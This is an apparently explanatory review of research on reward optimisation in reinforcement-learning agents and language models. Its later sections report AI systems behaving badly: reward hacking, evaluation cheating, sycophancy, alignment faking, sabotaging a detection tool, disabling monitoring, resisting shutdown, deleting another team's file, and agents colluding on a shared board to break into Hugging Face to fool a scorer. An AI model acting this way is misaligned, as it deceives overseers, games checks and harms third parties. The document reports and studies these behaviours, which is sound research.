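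In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design with an actor-critic method and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Altering the plan changed the next move as intended 49% of the time on average. The figure was 82.5% when success in any of three alternative directions counted, provided the move didn't obviously ruin the level.

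They also explained why the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Training had apparently taught it to use the extra steps to compute. Most of these circles began in the first five steps, and the network's plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to wait for six steps before it moved removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could also stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, the networks replaced many of the circles with waiting.

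The studies disagree about whether the network compares alternative plans. Bush and colleagues saw the network form a route, drop it when it was blocked and find another, which they interpret as evaluation. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigned a value to each of several plans and picked the best, although its authors had low confidence in this result.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels correspond to directions, and high activity at a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there. The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps so that another route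 can replace it. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the others. This selects a route, but not necessarily by predicting how much reward each would bring.

Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The connections encode how each move changes a position, so the network had learned part of a model of the game. Strengthening them by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

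"Model-free" therefore describes the training method, not the system it produces. This matters for the dispute over whether reward becomes a system's goal, because a policy trained by a method that never plans may still plan. The Sokoban studies don't settle what such a policy plans for. They also don't show that planning is common, since the network they examined repeats its computation and has a grid of memory cells that matches the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simplified *Pac-Man*, but left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

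### When a short horizon fails to hide an incentive

In the MONA experiments, a short horizon removed the incentive to prepare later tricks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee this. It studied learners that could raise their scores by changing their later inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

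In one test for reinforcement learners, the agent plays a game against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it can't observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of zero should ignore the next step and defect.

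REINFORCE did so in nearly every case. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate. The selection step could favour learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Replacing the selection step with a second REINFORCE loop had the same effect, but only when that loop added up rewards over more than one step.

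Q-learning sometimes failed without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time. If the agent's previous choice were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the estimated values would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner that explores only one time in ten mostly repeats its previous choice, so most of its defections follow another defection and earn −0.5, while cooperating twice in a row earns 0. Each time it switches to defecting, the estimated value of defecting falls, and it can switch back to cooperating. Q-learning's convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because the agent can't see the state.

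A supervised version of the test gave a similar result. The task was to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, and a bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict next time. Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but models trained with population-based training often did. Developers who choose between trained models by their longer-term results might therefore reintroduce an incentive that the training method had hidden.

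Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by swapping the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most cases, though with ten learners and very frequent selection it still reached 20%. The swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Recommendations changed readers' interests by design in this simulation, so it provides no evidence about how much they do so in reality.

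### From small agents to large models

A single clear case can refute a general claim, such as that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal or that model-free training can't produce planning. Small agents also make it possible to isolate causes, because researchers can retrain them dozens of times, which nobody can do with a large language model. Whether Rainbow drank the whisky depended on one update rule, and changing where the coin appeared in 2% of levels altered what agents trained with PPO pursued.

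These experiments can't show how common such behaviour is in large pretrained models. Their designers chose environments where it could easily appear, with a button near the corridor or a coin that never moved. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, a set of tests like theirs can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none. The agents also started with random weights and knew nothing beyond one game, so training couldn't build on existing ideas about coins, supervisors or tests.

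Researchers have since given the grids to language models as text, but a model may have already read about the tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to limit this by telling the model only what is on the grid, which character it controls and which moves it can make. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also turns the same problems into office tasks, such as moving a database or reviewing a document for compliance.

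## Experiments on trained language models

Researchers have also tested several of the predicted effects directly on language models. Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and outsiders can't fully inspect the models' pretraining data.

### Pushing a policy against a reward model

Measuring how answers get worse when a policy optimises a reward model's score too hard would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against a small model while tracking the gold model's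 score.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

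where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-$n$ has its highest gold score at $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 150 samples, and the whole gain is gone at $d = 4$, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

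Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length well after length stops helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, truly 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. True quality rises half as fast as the score, but it doesn't fall.

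Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier and did not improve it at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

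The main objection is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment measures how a small reward model differs from a large one. It does not measure how human labels differ from what people want.

### How the curve has held up

Newer work has mostly confirmed the pattern but has also shown that it isn't universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

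Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They treat the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. (The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above.) A limit $K$ on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

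$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising $K$ by about 2.3, and going further risks optimising the reward model's errors.

The experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest reward models, though, the data couldn't distinguish this formula from $\log M$. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, following the KL-penalised optimum, rather than training a policy.

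In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters. An inexpensive language model scored each answer against a list of criteria such as "well-organized". Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded the same policy on a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge would raise or lower its scores without changing their trend, so the diverging trends are better evidence that the policy was exploiting the training judge than the size of the gap is. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could still make errors that grow as the policy changes.

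The remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut is always rewarded. On the science questions, this raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score late in training by up to 7 points. It slowed the decline, but even the best version lost 16.4 points from its peak.

An imperfect reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is then wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so selecting the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that the policy can easily produce. If they do, quality can fall from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions got 50% of 84 test questions right at step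 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It had switched from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four, while its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

The shortcuts are often simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, a search agent earned separate points for searching often, giving citations that looked well supported, and following the required format. Its training score was about 0.50 when its share of exactly correct answers had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

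### New abilities or more reliable ones

With an automatic check on the final answer, a policy has less room to exploit errors in the score, and average accuracy usually rises. A higher average can come from solving new problems or from solving the old ones more often. *Pass@k* helps to separate the two. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, which for a problem the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt is

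$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%, because the model would almost certainly have solved both problems within 256 attempts before training and solves only the first afterwards.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k =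 128$. The table shows how a seven-billion-parameter model performed on 821 test problems over the course of GRPO training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. On 30 competition problems, one base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also found, for two problems, that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but does not produce new ways of reasoning. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns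 to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

They suggest that the reason is the difference between language and games. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves and still finish games. A language model that departs far from its pretrained behaviour nearly always writes nonsense, which receives no reward, so training reinforces solutions the model was already likely to write.

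One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level set and for 5 of the 6 clear cases from the competition. Guessing isn't possible in the same way in programming, where the code must pass every test, and the curves crossed there too.

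Their own figures also show that the narrowing takes time. They trained the same base model with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. On the test problems, three of the six trained models had a pass@256 very slightly above the base model's, and pass@1 ranged only from 23.8% to 28.1% across the six. The choice of algorithm made much less difference than whether the model was trained with any of them.

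### Replies to the sharpening result

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with the current policy. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. These gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and some mathematics tasks showed little or no gain.

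The table above suggests that longer training makes things worse, so length alone can't account for the difference. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation based on pass@k itself. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The effect of a small improvement in $p$ on pass@k is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

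which is practically zero for $k = 256$ as soon as $p$ reaches 10% or so. If a model gets one of eight practice attempts right, its success rate is probably around 12.5%, and 256 attempts would then almost always solve the problem. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 noticeably, but it still changes the shared parameters and can make the model worse at others.

In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, almost all the gain in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) came early in training. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end of training, the model solved 64.3% of its training problems in at least seven of eight attempts.

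Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no learning signal from such groups, but training can still make the failed attempts less likely if each wrong answer receives a reward of −1 and no group average is subtracted. This method raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when training makes new problems solvable.

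It is harder to tell whether these gains are new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Raising that rate to one in ten would look like a new ability in the experiment, even though the model could already produce the solution. The distinction hardly matters for most practical purposes, because nobody would sample a thousand answers and check them all. It matters more for predicting what training can do, since training can't reinforce a solution the model never samples.

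The outcome also depends on what the model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training from the same pretrained checkpoint. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when it followed supervised training on worked solutions to the same questions, it mainly sharpened the model. The authors attribute this to the supervised stage having already shown the model solutions it might otherwise have discovered. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show whether the curves would cross with more attempts, as they often did for Yue and colleagues.

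Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct label. Training on common digits lowered pass@k, while training on rare digits raised it until the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage in this way. In language models, too, they found that training on hard problems widened the range of solvable problems the most, but that prolonging it damaged performance on easy ones.

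This would explain why puzzles and mathematics give opposite results. The model has little to forget about unfamiliar puzzles, so the gains are visible. It has already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so losses on easier problems can outweigh gains on harder ones. The digit experiment isolates the cause well, but a classifier with ten possible outputs is much simpler than a model that writes pages of reasoning.

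Two analyses of the models' internals fit the view that most of this training is shallow. Nguyen and colleagues approximated the trained models well by treating the change in parameters as a small linear adjustment to the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training altered the distribution of outputs but left the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. A shallow change can still have large effects on behaviour, since it can make the model nearly always write a solution that it previously wrote only rarely.

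### Why answers become less varied

The fall in pass@k at large $k$ is partly a loss of variety, and a short calculation shows how it can happen even when every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem, with A and B correct and C wrong, and their probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The expected reward is 0.4. If each answer has its own logit, the policy gradient for a logit is the answer's probability times its advantage:

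| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| B (correct) | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| C (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

A's logit rises three times as fast as B's only because the model samples A more often. As training continues, B may never catch up with A. This does no harm on this problem, but if B represents a method that other problems need, the model has become less likely to use it on those problems.

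Less random output only partly explains the trained models' lower pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised these models' sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, until their output was as random as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. More random word choice evidently doesn't bring back methods that have become improbable. Sampling 32 answers per problem in training instead of eight raised pass@128 slightly. A small KL penalty should have kept the policy close to its varied starting point, but it made pass@128 much lower and left pass@1 about the same.

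A developer whose users see one answer may accept this tradeoff. It is more harmful for systems that generate many candidate solutions and use a checker to select the best. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model no longer can, because these losses are not visible in a rising average.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

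Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a separate model on a simulated robot task. Among versions that had reached the same accuracy on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

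The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. This is surprising because the measure uses no data from the old tasks.

The example with three answers shows why on-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. The nearest policy that is always correct removes C and keeps A and B in their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92. Even if training drops B, the divergence is only $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always use B would produce an equally accurate model with a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. The demonstrator has no reason to prefer solutions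 that are already likely under the model, whereas on-policy training can reinforce only what the model samples. Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards and no explicit KL penalty.

A comparison of four methods tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. The two methods that sampled from the current policy caused less forgetting, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that what matters is the distribution of the training data, not the reinforcement learning algorithm itself.

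The main limits on this finding are the size of the models and the length of the training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* agrees with it, since the model trained by reinforcement learning alone kept its performance outside mathematics, while the versions with supervised training got worse. But Nguyen and colleagues' models forgot easy problems when training on hard ones went on for long enough. On-policy training slows the model's movement away from its starting point, but enough training will still move it a long way. Because the model changes slowly, it also keeps old faults along with old abilities.

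### Improvement from random rewards

If training mainly strengthens what a model already does, even a poor reward might sometimes improve its performance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with deliberately bad rewards. The table shows the improvement on a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
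|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, regardless of the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward is as likely to favour one answer as another, so its average gradient should be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to PPO's clip, which GRPO also uses. The clip sets limits at 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so a random reward can keep raising it, while a random penalty stops lowering it at 0.72. A token at 0.01 can reach both its limits, 0.012 and 0.008. Over many random updates, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. When the researchers removed the clip, or made only one update per batch so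 that it never applied, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

This bias helps only if the model's most common habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while working on a problem, although it could not run the code. Its answers were more accurate when it wrote code. Training with random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. Rewarding the model just for writing Python also improved its accuracy.

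Attempts to repeat the result on other models mostly failed, beginning with Shao and colleagues' own. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards and sometimes got worse, though correct rewards still helped them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the Qwen model the first 60% of problems from the same test set. It reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time but could not do this for problems published after its release, so it had probably seen the test during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains.

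*Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping causes the gains. It argues that the clip's direct learning signal is too weak to teach the model anything, and that under random rewards clipping mainly makes the policy less random. It also reports gains on models for which contamination is a less likely explanation. On either account, a large gain on a familiar benchmark doesn't prove that the reward taught the model something.

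Possible memorisation affects how far to trust the other experiments. Yue, Chen and their colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and well-known mathematics problems. If a model has memorised some of the answers, its pass@256 before training will overstate what it could already work out. Memorisation is less of a concern for Yue and colleagues' results on Llama and on recent programming problems. Any comparison of rewards now needs a random-reward control and at least one model from another family.

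### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

A habit that training strengthens may also affect tasks that were not part of the training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this for cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on programming tests, through either additional training documents or hints in the prompt. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments of the kind used for Claude that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program with a success code before any test had run.

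The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the point where it did, its behaviour also got worse on tests that had nothing to do with passing programming tasks:

- Asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts.
- Asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its responses.
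- In other scenarios it cooperated with supposed hackers or tried to disable monitoring.

None of these behaviours had earned a reward. Ordinary safety training based on human preferences then made the model behave well in conversations similar to those in that training, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

The most informative experiment changed only how the training prompt described cheating. In some runs, the prompt said that exploiting the grader was acceptable, or even helpful for finding faults in the environment. The model cheated just as much, in over 99% of attempts by the end, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. They argue that pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing forbidden cheating also reinforces a more general tendency to behave badly, and that permitting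 the cheating in the prompt removes this link.

In this controlled comparison, the reward and the rewarded actions stay almost the same, but the resulting behaviour differs greatly. This supports Turner's argument that reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns to pursue.

The main objection is that the set-up was unnatural. The researchers told the model about the tricks and selected environments where these would work, so the study doesn't show how often such cheating arises in ordinary training. Many of the tests for wider misbehaviour used artificial scenarios. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the model and the coding environments are private.

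Experiments with supervised fine-tuning support the general effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with words that a crude grader would count. The model then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including trying to avoid being shut down. Betley and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which matches the result of inoculation prompting.

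In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that a model which learns to exploit one scoring system acquires a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy carries over to deception and evading oversight. The results of inoculation prompting are hard to explain on this view, because the inoculated model had just as much practice at exploiting the grader. The survey's account might still explain how cheating spreads from one grader to another, which is a narrower claim. Most reports of reward hacking can't help decide between the two accounts, because they measure behaviour only on the task itself. *Better Call Reward*, for example, records the legal model's accuracy and style, not its conduct on unrelated tasks.

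Inoculation prompting has practical limits too. It is meant to contain the consequences of cheating during training rather than prevent it, so the developer still gets a model that has practised exploiting tests. The developer also has to suspect in advance that an environment rewards cheating, and in that case it may be better to repair the environment.

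## Observations of systems in use

Reports on released models and models that developers use internally show how systems behave outside experiments designed to bring out a particular fault. Developers and outside evaluators who work with them write most of these reports, which rarely describe the training in much detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*: it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

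OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

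Changing the weight given to user ratings can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights.

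Before release, OpenAI's evaluations of the update's capability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These trials measured user ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Since the reward was also based on user ratings, the trials were unlikely to reveal a fault in it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

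OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This resembles the experiments on overoptimisation, but in those experiments a second model revealed the decline in quality, whereas OpenAI recognised the problem from early use and feedback after the release.

OpenAI could compare the update with the previous version, so there is little doubt that the update caused the change. The evidence about the thumbs-up signal is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only that signal. It also found that stored memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and these can affect a model's answers without further training.

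### Cheating on evaluations

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

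The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's success rate depends on how cheating is scored. A model that completes four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two has a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four of six) if the cheating attempts are discarded. None of these figures measures how many tasks the model could have completed honestly, because it might have been able to solve some of the four without cheating.

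METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but the result then depends on how much cheating METR detects. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

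*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most of them did not admit it when asked.

In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a benchmark called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75%, and Grok was at 78%.

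In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from a different test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

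Claude Opus 5.5's rates of 11% and 4.1% show that such figures depend on the test, but models also differ substantially on the same test. If all these developers train on automatically checked rewards, as seems likely, such training doesn't lead to one fixed rate of cheating. Developers may differ in how well they repair faulty checkers, or in their other training. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate, and a researcher on CheatBench told IT Brew that a simple instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

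A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI has acknowledged that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model's written reasoning discusses how its work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI also warns in the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

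METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved far less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to evade detection. On this view, the lower rates in newer tests could mean either that training has improved or that the remaining problems are harder to see.

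### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' actions and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

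The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. They soon found a way to work out the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

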